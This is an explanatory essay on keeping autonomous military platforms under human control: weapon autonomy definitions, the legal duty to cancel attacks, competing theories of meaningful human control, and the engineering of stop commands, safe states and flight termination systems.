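# Emergency Shutdown and Continuous Human Accountability for Autonomous Military Platforms

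## Autonomous military platforms and the duties to stop, limit and record them

An autonomous military platform is an aircraft, vessel, ground vehicle or fixed gun mount that can carry out some of its tasks without an operator directing each step. On an armed platform, those tasks may include choosing a target and firing at it. Ships have carried guns that can do this since the 1980s, and the war in Ukraine has brought similar functions to cheap drones. Militaries, legislators and treaty negotiators now make much the same demands of all these platforms: that an operator be able to stop the platform, that it stop on its own when it leaves the limits people set, that it record what it sensed and did, and that a named person answer for the result.

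How hard these demands are to meet depends a good deal on who chose the target, which is what the standard definitions measure.

### Who selects the target

States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Lawyers and analysts often borrow the definition in the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which they usually cite as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. An engagement is one use of force against a target, from selection to effect. The definition depends on the operator's part in the attack, not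 on how advanced the machinery is, so even a gun that follows a few fixed rules can be autonomous.

The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements before damage reaches unacceptable levels, including when the weapon fails. Its glossary defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks, crew mistakes and unforeseen battlefield situations. Operators therefore have to recognise many kinds of failure, including jamming, which may also cut them off from the weapon.

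The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon system chooses its targets. The weapon may find, track and rank potential targets, control when it fires and guide itself to the target, provided its designers intend it to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The department defines "specific target group" narrowly, to include a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank in general.

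Public debate more often refers to a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and firing. The Congressional Research Service matches the loop terms to the directive's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, an operator-supervised one has a human on the loop, and a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself has the human out of the loop. This is slightly misleading because it contrasts weapons with a human on the loop with autonomous ones, whereas the directive's glossary classes a supervised weapon as autonomous, since it needs no further input to fire. The attack goes ahead unless the person on the loop vetoes it.

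### Four weapons on the scale

Michael Horowitz, a Penn professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that roughly 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range. When too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets them and fires automatically. In that mode the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon system. If the crew can stop it firing before it does unacceptable damage, it is operator-supervised and the crew is on the loop.

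The Department of Defense classes radar-seeking homing missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the target they selected. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar in an area launches the missile, which flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz points out that nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch, and that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. The pilot still counts as "in the loop", although nobody can call the missile back, while the Phalanx crew counts only as "on the loop", although it can switch its weapon off. These terms describe who chose the target, so they are a poor guide to whether anyone can stop the weapon.

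Horowitz describes a drone that picks its own target. It is a loitering munition, which flies to an area, searches it and destroys itself in the attack. An onboard image classifier, trained on pictures of Russian tanks, checks images until it finds a match, and the drone then strikes. The person who launched it chose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular tank. Because a model of tank is not a specific target group, the drone is an autonomous weapon system. If nobody can communicate with it after launch, the human is out of the loop.

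Some Ukrainian drones are close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A pilot flies the drone towards a target, and onboard software flies the last kilometre if jamming cuts the link. The drone is semi-autonomous if the software keeps to the pilot's target and autonomous if it falls back on choosing from a stored library of permitted targets, but an observer on the ground could not tell which it was doing.

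The newest systems are harder to classify, mainly because public descriptions leave out who or what decides to fire. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them, as the law lecturer Elliot Winter reports in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. If a Marine approves each target, Bullfrog is semi-autonomous. If it picks targets and fires unprompted while a Marine watches, it is in the same category as the Phalanx. Its selection also doesn't prove that units already have it in service.

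Of the drones in the field in 2026, Russia's V2U is probably the closest to full autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it fully autonomous but is inconsistent. It states in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has only come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. It seems safer to treat the V2U's full autonomy as a claim than as an established fact.

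Bondar and Mande also think the definition is too easy to read as a description of hardware. They want it to cover the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets to weapons and determines when to strike, because target selection increasingly happens in that software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also sees disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means but argues for updating the existing terms. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended in early September, and the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

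### The duty to call off an attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to the people who use a weapon, whatever the weapon is called. Under the rule of distinction, they may direct attacks only at combatants, fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its online casebook. Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect harm to civilians and civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires steps that help them follow the other two rules, such as verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and giving effective warning where circumstances permit.

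Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the fullest written version of the precautions. The protocol came into force on 7 December 1978, and 169 states had agreed to be bound by it by April 2010, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it. American forces are still subject to customary law, the rules that develop from what states consistently do and accept as binding, and the ICRC finds that customary law contains parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities.

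Article 57(2)(b) requires people to cancel or suspend an attack they have already ordered or begun if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that publishes guides to this law, adds that forces cannot rely exclusively on estimates they made beforehand and must also take account of changes on the ground during the fighting.

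To call off an attack, a person has to learn that the facts have changed and then act on the weapon before it strikes. A soldier with a rifle does both by looking and not pulling the trigger, but the commander of an autonomous weapon system may be unable to do one or both. If the tank-hunting drone searches for half an hour and a group of refugees takes shelter beside the only tank in the area during that time, the commander may be unable to see them or to send the drone an order. A stop command, together with enough information to know when to use it, lets a person carry out the duty to call off the attack, and in that sense Article 57(2)(b) is the legal basis for a stop capability.

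Artillery shells and radar-seeking missiles cannot be recalled, and states have not generally treated either as unlawful for that reason, so it would be too strong to conclude that every weapon must have a recall mechanism. Where recall is impossible, the law focuses mainly on the decision to launch, including how certain the target is, how long the weapon will be active, and who might enter its path. This works tolerably well for a flight of seconds or minutes. The longer a weapon searches on its own, the less reliable an estimate made at launch becomes, and the stronger the case for being able to recall it. Whether the law also requires "meaningful human control" over each attack is a separate dispute.

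The ship's gun falls under a looser rule, Article 57(4), which requires each party to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in military operations at sea or in the air. Quéguiner notes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that customary law certainly prescribes more detailed measures in those settings. A strike from a ship or an aircraft against a target on land still comes under the fuller list of precautions, including the duty to cancel or suspend the attack.

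### Why the duty falls on people

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", but the article does not specify by whom. Lawyers infer the answer from the structure of the rules. The CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, assigns the precautions in attack to those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. A weapon is not among them, and it cannot join a treaty, receive an order in the legal sense or stand trial. The Department of Defense likewise places the duty of care, and the duty to follow the law of war, on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. Horowitz holds that the requirement of human responsibility is the same for a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile and an autonomous weapon system.

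None of this forbids a commander to delegate part of the checking to a machine. Winter quotes Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, who finds no rules of humanitarian law that "necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines". Software that aborts an attack when it detects a bus among the trucks may well be a better precaution than a tired operator watching a poor video feed. Winter prefers human supervision throughout the operation, largely because such software can carry over biases from its training data and its designers. On either view, the software is equipment that people use to try to meet their duty. If it fails to detect the bus, an investigator would ask whether those people had good reason to rely on it.

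The case is harder if the software registers the bus but takes no action, and nobody is reading its output. The protocol does not define when a fact "becomes apparent", or to whom. A commander could hardly escape the duty by arranging not to look, but it is unsettled how far the duty extends to data that no person could have read in time.

### Five safeguards

Practical proposals for keeping people in charge of these weapons come down to a handful of safeguards, and each addresses a different failure.

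- A stop command is an operator's order that ends some or all of a platform's functions (the popular name is "kill switch"), and it catches an attack that a person can see going wrong while there is still time to end it.
- Automatic limits, such as a boundary, a time limit or a self-destruct mechanism, deal with a platform that has strayed or lost contact and that no operator can reach.
- An accountability log, a continuous record of what the system sensed, computed and did and of what people ordered or approved, is for the wrongful strike whose cause investigators could otherwise only guess at.
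- Naming an answerable person in advance prevents a situation in which the operator, the commander and the manufacturer each point to someone else.
- Developer control over production and updates catches a defect that sits in every copy of the software, where no single crew could find or repair it.

Each of these duties can have military disadvantages. If a ship's gun stops at the wrong moment, for example, its crew may be killed. The Department of Defense acknowledges such disadvantages in its definition of failure. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements (uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target) to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

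Several of these safeguards already have official backing. In an April 2026 summary that Winter quotes, the chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons called on states to ensure timely deactivation, a defined perimeter of operation and a responsible chain of command. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 lists "controllable" among the properties fielded AI systems should have and includes clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command.

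Developer control is more contentious. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum requires agencies to write contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The access a company needs to repair every copy of its software would often also let it switch those copies off.

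## What "meaningful human control" requires, and whether an off switch provides it

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. British ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor, and added that it would be "only a small technical step" for the aircraft to fire based on its own sensor data. Article 36 objected that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, and that this alone is not sufficient control. If it were, an aircraft that fires without human approval would also satisfy the ministers' promise.

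For each attack, Article 36 wanted operators to have adequate information about the target area, the likely effects, and why an object had been suggested as a target. It also wanted a person to start the attack with a positive act, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for the outcome. The list, which Article 36 did not present as complete, does not include a way to stop an attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics and other experts, asked for one in May 2014. Its minimum standards, which Horowitz and Scharre (2015) reproduce in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, include "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack".

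Article 36 (2016) was more cautious in a paper for United Nations talks. It assumed that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not really in control. It called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the potential to intervene, and accountability that reaches the people who make and maintain the system as well as the commander. It suggested that a capacity to stop the weapon "may be necessary" if it operates for a longer period, because the information behind the original decision goes out of date and the commander's intentions may change.

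Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search an area for tanks for up to two hours, and the crew can recall it only while it is in radio contact. The link fails after forty minutes, but the munition keeps searching and strikes a tank at minute ninety. At launch, the commander had good reason to think no civilians were nearby. But a car moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers less than 7 kilometres in ten minutes and 80 in two hours. Ignoring the size of the search area itself, civilians could drive into it from a region 144 times larger during a two-hour search than during a ten-minute one. Roads and checkpoints would change the figure, but this is roughly why Article 36 holds that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less control. In the words of Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), the commander has specified a "what" rather than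 a "where and when".

The phrase "meaningful human control" lost some of its precision as it quickly spread. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that many speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. According to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the US government has consistently opposed the phrase because it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't have. United Nations negotiators now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch has told them that the substance matters more than the term.

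### Tracking and tracing

The most developed theory of meaningful human control is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). It builds on an account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza of when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Their account requires that whatever produced the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot leave the house, fails the first condition because his decision-making does not respond well enough to a reason he accepts. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the second condition because they have adopted the coin as their method, so they cannot blame it for the result.

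Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system, including its operators and software, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. In a strike, the system would have to detect children if they were at the target, report none if there were none, and change its behaviour if the children's presence changed what the responsible people had reason to do.

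A good record is not enough to pass this test. Researchers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. It did well, but they found that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A tank classifier could have the same defect and still perform perfectly on a test range.

Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The standard illustration is a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose earlier to drink.

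The same person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know exactly where the software fails but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the software. Everyone has acted in good faith, yet nobody satisfies the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, however, can satisfy both tracking and tracing, because meaningful human control makes the attack attributable to the commander but does not make it right.

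### What a bare off switch adds

Giving the munition's crew an off switch alone would help with tracking, because a person's reasons could then change what the weapon does. But if children approach the tank, the crew has to find out, decide in time and get the order to the munition, and the munition has to end its attack safely. If each of these four steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would work only about two times in three. The switch can also only cancel an attack. It cannot correct a classifier that has learned to look for snow, and it does not help with mistakes the crew cannot see.

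For forty minutes in the example, the system tracks the crew's reasons about as well as their video feed and attention allow. After that, it responds only to what the designers and the commander built in. Those built-in responses may be enough in some places. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that engineers can also improve tracking by simplifying the surroundings, for instance by giving automated cars their own lanes, away from cyclists. A munition searching a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic might track the relevant reasons tolerably well without a switch.

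An off switch seems to do better on tracing, since an identifiable person could have pressed it. But this person may understand very little. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person fires the weapon without meaningful control. Someone who holds a stop button but has no idea when to press it has little more control. They are easy to blame afterwards, but that would not satisfy the tracing condition.

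Tracing responsibility therefore means examining what people did before the launch. Van den Hoven has applied the idea to pilots, who normally defer to automatic collision-avoidance systems in an emergency but can override them. A pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. If they skip the check and are later locked in, their responsibility traces back to that omission. If they could not reasonably have discovered the fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers, who have a duty to make such checks possible. The munition's commander should likewise ask how far the radio reaches and what happens beyond that range. If the commander knew that the link would probably fail after forty minutes and authorised two hours anyway, responsibility for the strike at minute ninety traces back to that decision, whatever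 the crew did with the switch.

### Control while the attack is under way

Many campaigners want people to stay involved after launch. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic insist that people must control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

The best argument for this is the legal one Article 36 made in its 2016 paper. People have to apply the rules of distinction and proportionality to each attack. If militaries are free to call everything that happens in a district over two hours a single "attack", one approval at launch can cover events that nobody has assessed. Human judgement would then play a steadily smaller part, even though the written rules hadn't changed.

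Sari (2026) makes the point more precise by dividing the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and identifying the particular person or object. The duty applies to whatever the weapon actually strikes, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. This seems right about the munition. At launch the commander can judge that enemy tanks in the area are lawful targets, but cannot verify a tank that has not yet arrived. Sari maps how operators and machines share the steps, and nothing in this argument implies that a person must carry out every one. But at minute ninety the munition's software is doing part of the verification, so somebody needs good grounds for relying on it.

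Some who want people involved during the attack do not consider a veto sufficient. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018), who chairs ICRAC, rejects systems in which a program selects the target and a person has a limited time to object. He argues that people under time pressure tend to accept the machine's suggestion and stop looking for doubts. He also objects that the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which in his view undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. His conditions include the power to abort an attack, but he also requires awareness of the target area, active involvement in the attack and enough time to deliberate.

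Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) slightly modify Sharkey's scale. At the corresponding level of their version, a human supervises and "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack", with no mention of restricted time. The difference matters in practice because a crew can veto both a munition that gives them five seconds' notice before it dives and one that circles for ten minutes while they study the picture, but only the second gives them time to deliberate. Sharkey's complaint about the default applies to both. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), a philosophical paper, is more permissive. It accepts some weapons with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions, but argues for a ban on those with the human out of the loop. On that view, the munition could be acceptable at launch and prohibited at minute forty.

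The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more weight on what the weapon may attack. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon finds it, whereas a tank is much less likely to become a civilian object. The munition passes this test, but it could still fail the requirement that users be able to anticipate and limit its effects, since there may be civilians near the tank when it strikes. In 2023, the ICRC and the United Nations also jointly called for effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation, according to *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems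 Debate*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Human Rights Watch would go further and prohibit any system that inherently lacks meaningful control.

### Control by prior command

Horowitz and Scharre think that meaningful human control should not require the power to abort an attack, since nobody could call back a thrown stone or a catapult's projectile. They argue that a definition of control that excludes most weapons in history cannot explain what is new about autonomy, and that states are unlikely to adopt it. They would instead require informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a weapon whose testing and whose operators' training make it controllable. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range meets this standard, despite depending entirely on sensors and computers.

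Others place the control in the military's procedures. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that no rule requires a weapon itself to distinguish civilians or calculate proportionality, provided that people decide when and how to use it in the conditions at the time. Horowitz gives the more recent example of a missile with an AI-enabled seeker that a pilot launches where communications are impossible. He finds human judgement at two levels, because a commander authorised the use of force and the pilot fired the missile, even though nobody can overrule it afterwards. He considers an autonomous tank a much harder case because there are many more situations and targets on the ground.

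Wood (2026) details how prior control might work. An anti-tank weapon may be able to use radar, acoustic and seismic signatures to tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. Users can therefore keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night when farmers are at home. They can also specify the target's signature, restrict the area, and program the weapon to deactivate itself after an hour. Wood argues that such limits make the weapon an extension of the user's will, and that a demand for live control over every attack is a ban in disguise. It would rule out missile defences that have to react faster than people can.

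Wood also criticizes the tracking condition, using the example of a thermostat that keeps an office at the temperature its owner chose but cannot detect that a visitor with a medical condition needs the room warmer. Wood argues that the owner still controls the thermostat and has simply neglected the visitor. Wood has a point if the condition applies to the device by itself, since the law doesn't expect weapons to respond to moral reasons. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to people and machines together, and allow them to satisfy it partly by changing the surroundings. Sending the anti-tank weapon out at night seems to be a way of tracking the farmers' safety. The two accounts disagree mainly about negligence. For Wood, someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is exercising it criminally. If Wood is right, a munition can be under meaningful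 human control and still be used carelessly, so the requirement to take care has to come from somewhere else.

Prior control could justify the two-hour search in a desert that both sides know to be empty, but it is a much weaker justification near a town. The munition, unlike a thrown stone, picks its target in flight. Horowitz and Scharre's own requirement of sufficient information becomes harder to meet the longer the munition searches, and Wood accepts that users need more extensive precautions as the time and distance between launch and impact grow. Their theories don't require a recall, but they seem to require a shorter search. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, takes a middle course that fits the example well. It argues that relying on an autonomous weapon may satisfy the law in some circumstances, while others may call for a good deal of direct human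 involvement.

### Hold, tight and free

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, believes militaries already have a scale for telling these circumstances apart. In an opinion column for Blaze Media, he proposes governing autonomous weapons by weapons control statuses, the orders that set when air defence crews and ground units may fire.

| Status | What the unit may engage | Thibeau's example for an autonomous weapon |
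|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | A dense city such as Tehran, with a person authorising each engagement |
| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile | Warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait |
| Weapons free | Any target not positively identified as friendly | The same zone, where civilian traffic is minimal |

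The proposal is attractive because commanders know the vocabulary, they can vary the status by place and mission, and each status is a named decision that someone is responsible for, which helps with tracing. It also matches a widely shared intuition that autonomy is more acceptable in some settings than in others. Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader who opposes leaving lethal decisions in close ground combat to machines, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

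But the statuses were designed for units that can tell what they are looking at and hear a new order. "Positively identified" means something different when it refers to a classifier's score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be. Weapons free also treats an unidentified fishing boat as a target, which raises Sharkey's objection about defaults. A change of status is a kind of stop command and needs the same link. A commander might launch the munition under weapons tight, then change to weapons hold at minute sixty because refugees are on the road. Human gunners with a working radio would stop, but a munition that lost its link twenty minutes earlier would keep operating under weapons tight.

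### Whether a veto is control

A power to veto lets a person control whether an attack continues, but only if they can learn in time that it should stop and can get the order through. It does not let them control what the weapon selects. Even a person with full authority and a working radio can be badly wrong. Ramos recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that in Afghanistan in 2009 his snipers, his machine-gun team and the radio intercepts all pointed the same way, and he had no reason to doubt them. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

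A veto is also not always necessary, because limits set beforehand can provide enough control over a short attack in a place the commander understands well.

During a longer search, a veto provides meaningful control only in combination with several other conditions. The user has to understand what the weapon recognises and what it confuses. Limits on target, area and time must hold even when nobody can communicate with the weapon. While the veto is available, the person holding it needs current information about the target and enough time to think. Before launch, someone who understands the weapon must also know that they will be accountable for its actions.

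A commander can test how much a launch depends on the crew's ability to recall the munition by asking whether the launch would be justified without it. If it would, the recall is a useful extra precaution and losing the link is tolerable. If the launch is acceptable only because the crew can recall the munition, then the munition should lose permission to strike when the link is lost. Near a town, this means the munition should not have been free to attack at minute ninety. The rule has a military drawback, since an enemy can end the attack by jamming the radio.

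## How an operator stops a platform

A commander who launches a weapon only because the crew can call it off needs to know how often that will work. Success depends on more than the stop button. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the platform and send the order. The platform then has to recognise the order as genuine and carry it out until it reaches a safe state. This is the condition its designers intend it to enter after a stop, such as landed, disarmed or destroyed.

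### The stages of a stop

Faults are hardest for an operator to notice when one person watches several platforms, or when a faulty platform still sends normal-looking reports. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), a set of design and operating rules for military robots, gives no limit on how many robots one person can safely run, because nobody had the data to set one.

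An operator who has noticed a problem may still hesitate to stop the platform. Stopping it may waste an expensive aircraft or leave nearby troops without cover, and the operator may not know who has the authority to order the stop. Some operators will also wait because they expect the machine to break off by itself. In its directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense therefore calls for displays that trained operators readily understand, such as those that show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take.

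To send a stop order, the operator needs a working console and transmitter and a clear radio path. Hills, distance or enemy jamming can block the signal, and designers have to decide separately what the platform does when it receives no signal.

The platform must then check who sent the order. Under the 2007 guide, it should respond only to valid commands from an authorised controller, since otherwise an enemy could switch it off. But every check can also reject a genuine order, perhaps because a key has expired or one control station has just handed the platform over to another. For firing, the Department of Defense wanted at least two independent messages in the correct sequence, each from a separate action by the controller, but it set no such rule for stopping. Requiring two messages to fire and one to stop makes sense wherever a wrongful shot is worse than failing to fire, which may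 not be true of a ship's gun defending against incoming missiles.

A stop command can fail if the program that handles it has frozen. It can also fail because a moving vehicle has momentum and a fired bullet cannot be recalled. The guide requires that a controller be able to abort operations and return the system to a safe state "if possible".

After sending a stop command, the operator still doesn't know whether it has worked. A "stop sent" message shows only that the console sent the command. The Department of Defense wanted the platform's response to show both that it had received the command and that its condition had changed as intended. It also wanted crews to treat the platform as unsafe until they could verify otherwise. This matters to soldiers who have to approach an armed vehicle to unload it.

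These rules were largely new in 2007. Reviewers compared the guide's precepts with more than 115 policy documents, standards and similar texts, and found no department-wide or service policy that covered the precepts on valid commands, on aborting to a safe state, or on treating a platform as unsafe until someone has verified its state. The Department of Defense published an updated edition, the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, in 2021. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, now include the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

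Suppose each of the five stages (noticing, deciding, sending, authenticating and executing) works 99 times in 100, independently of the others. The whole chain then works about 95.1% of the time (0.99⁵), so roughly one attempted stop in twenty fails. For the chain to work 99.9% of the time, each stage could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts. Engineers may get a radio receiver close to that, but it is far too much to expect of a person watching a screen. If the operator notices only nine problems in ten, no improvement to the equipment can raise the chain's success rate above 90%.

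The stages are not independent, because jamming can block both the video feed and the stop order on the same mission. When failures coincide, the average success rate is slightly higher than the one obtained by multiplying the rates for each stage. But the failures are also concentrated in contested areas, where a crew may most need the stop, so a 99% average over a year of mostly quiet patrols is little guide to how reliably the stop works there.

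### Kinds of stop

"Stop" can mean anything from not firing the next round to blowing up the platform. The table lists the orders roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Order | What it ends | What continues | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | New shots | Movement, sensing and tracking | Rounds already in the air still land |
| Abort one engagement | The attack on one target | The mission, including attacks on other targets | The software selects the same target again |
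| Divert a munition in flight | The approach to the target | The flight, towards another point of impact | There are people at the new point |
| Return to manual control | The software's selection of targets | Everything else, with the operator in charge | The operator takes over without knowing what the platform is doing |
| Return home | The mission | Travel along a route back | A faulty, armed platform approaches its own side |
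| Cut power | Propulsion, and perhaps sensors and radio | Whatever motion the platform already had | An aircraft falls, a boat drifts |
| Destroy | The platform | Falling or flying debris | Nobody can undo it |

The ranking is rough because it depends on the platform. Cutting power to a parked ground vehicle is milder than sending it home across a minefield, but cutting power to most aircraft in flight amounts to destroying them.

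The terms used for stopping a platform can also be ambiguous. The Department of Defense defined "abort" as the premature end of "a function, procedure or mission", so a button with that label might cancel one attack or the whole sortie. For most units, "cease-fire" was an order to stop engaging a target, but for air defence artillery it meant to refrain from firing at an aircraft while continuing to track it. A crew trained on one console could easily misread the labels on another.

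Offering all seven orders separately gives the operator more control but also more to think about. For many platforms, a sensible compromise would be to make hold fire the immediate action, because it is quick and reversible, and let the operator choose the next step afterwards. This works badly for a munition that is already diving, because holding fire has no effect on a weapon that is itself the projectile.

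### What counts as a safe state

The Department of Defense defined a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment. By this definition, "weapons armed" is unsafe during transport but safe while the system is engaging a target. Designers therefore cannot pick a single safe state for all platforms, or even for all phases of one mission.

Ground vehicles come closest to stopping in the ordinary sense. The vehicle brakes, disarms its weapon and stays put. On a slope, it needs brakes that hold without power. It may also block the only road a convoy can use, or stop where the enemy can tow it away.

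A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its safe state is usually a set of actions, such as disarming its weapons and circling over empty ground until the operator decides where it should land. A small multirotor drone can descend on the spot or hover until its battery runs out, but descending over a crowd is unsafe.

If an operator cuts a boat's engine, wind and current will carry the boat, perhaps into a shipping lane or onto a shore. It will often be safer for the boat to hold position under power, with its lights on so that other vessels can avoid it, than to shut down completely.

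The hardest case is a one-way munition, such as the tank-hunting drone that a crew tries to recall when refugees approach. It carries a live warhead and limited fuel, and it may have no way to land. It can fly to a site chosen before launch and explode there, or it can disarm itself and crash, leaving an explosive charge for somebody to find. Either option may be acceptable in a desert but not in a town. The 2007 guide is of limited help because it covers systems designed to return or be recoverable, and it excludes missiles and rockets.

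For any of these platforms, the safest response can change within minutes as the platform moves from open sea to harbour or from farmland to suburb. A designer can handle this by storing several safe states and tying each to a location, but that adds more software that has to work in an emergency.

### Flight termination on test ranges

Missile and aircraft test ranges have the most developed practice in stopping machines. A flight termination system ends the flight of a vehicle that has gone astray before it can endanger people. American ranges use the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025), which military test ranges wrote with NASA and other federal agencies.

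During a test, range staff track the vehicle and receive data on its condition. If it threatens an area they have to protect, a safety officer sends the terminate command. A receiver on the vehicle passes the command to the arming devices, bypassing the flight computer. On a rocket, the system then disables the engines and breaks up solid fuel without detonating it. On an aircraft, forcing the control surfaces into a position that prevents gliding may be better than using explosives. Termination cannot be reversed once it starts.

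The standard addresses the weak stages of a stop in several ways. The termination system must work whatever happens to the rest of the vehicle, even while the vehicle is out of control or breaking up, so it has its own primary power source. No single failure may disable it, so designers normally install two separate sets of components as far apart as possible, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. A remotely piloted aircraft with an onboard autopilot needs at least one termination path that does not depend on its ordinary control link. The ordinary link serves as a backup and must not be able to override the independent path.

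The Range Commanders Council also separates the decision to terminate from the project team. Range safety staff operate the console themselves, and the organisation testing the vehicle may not activate the termination system without their approval. Engineers who have spent years on a missile have every reason to delay terminating its flight, while the range officer's main concern is the people underneath.

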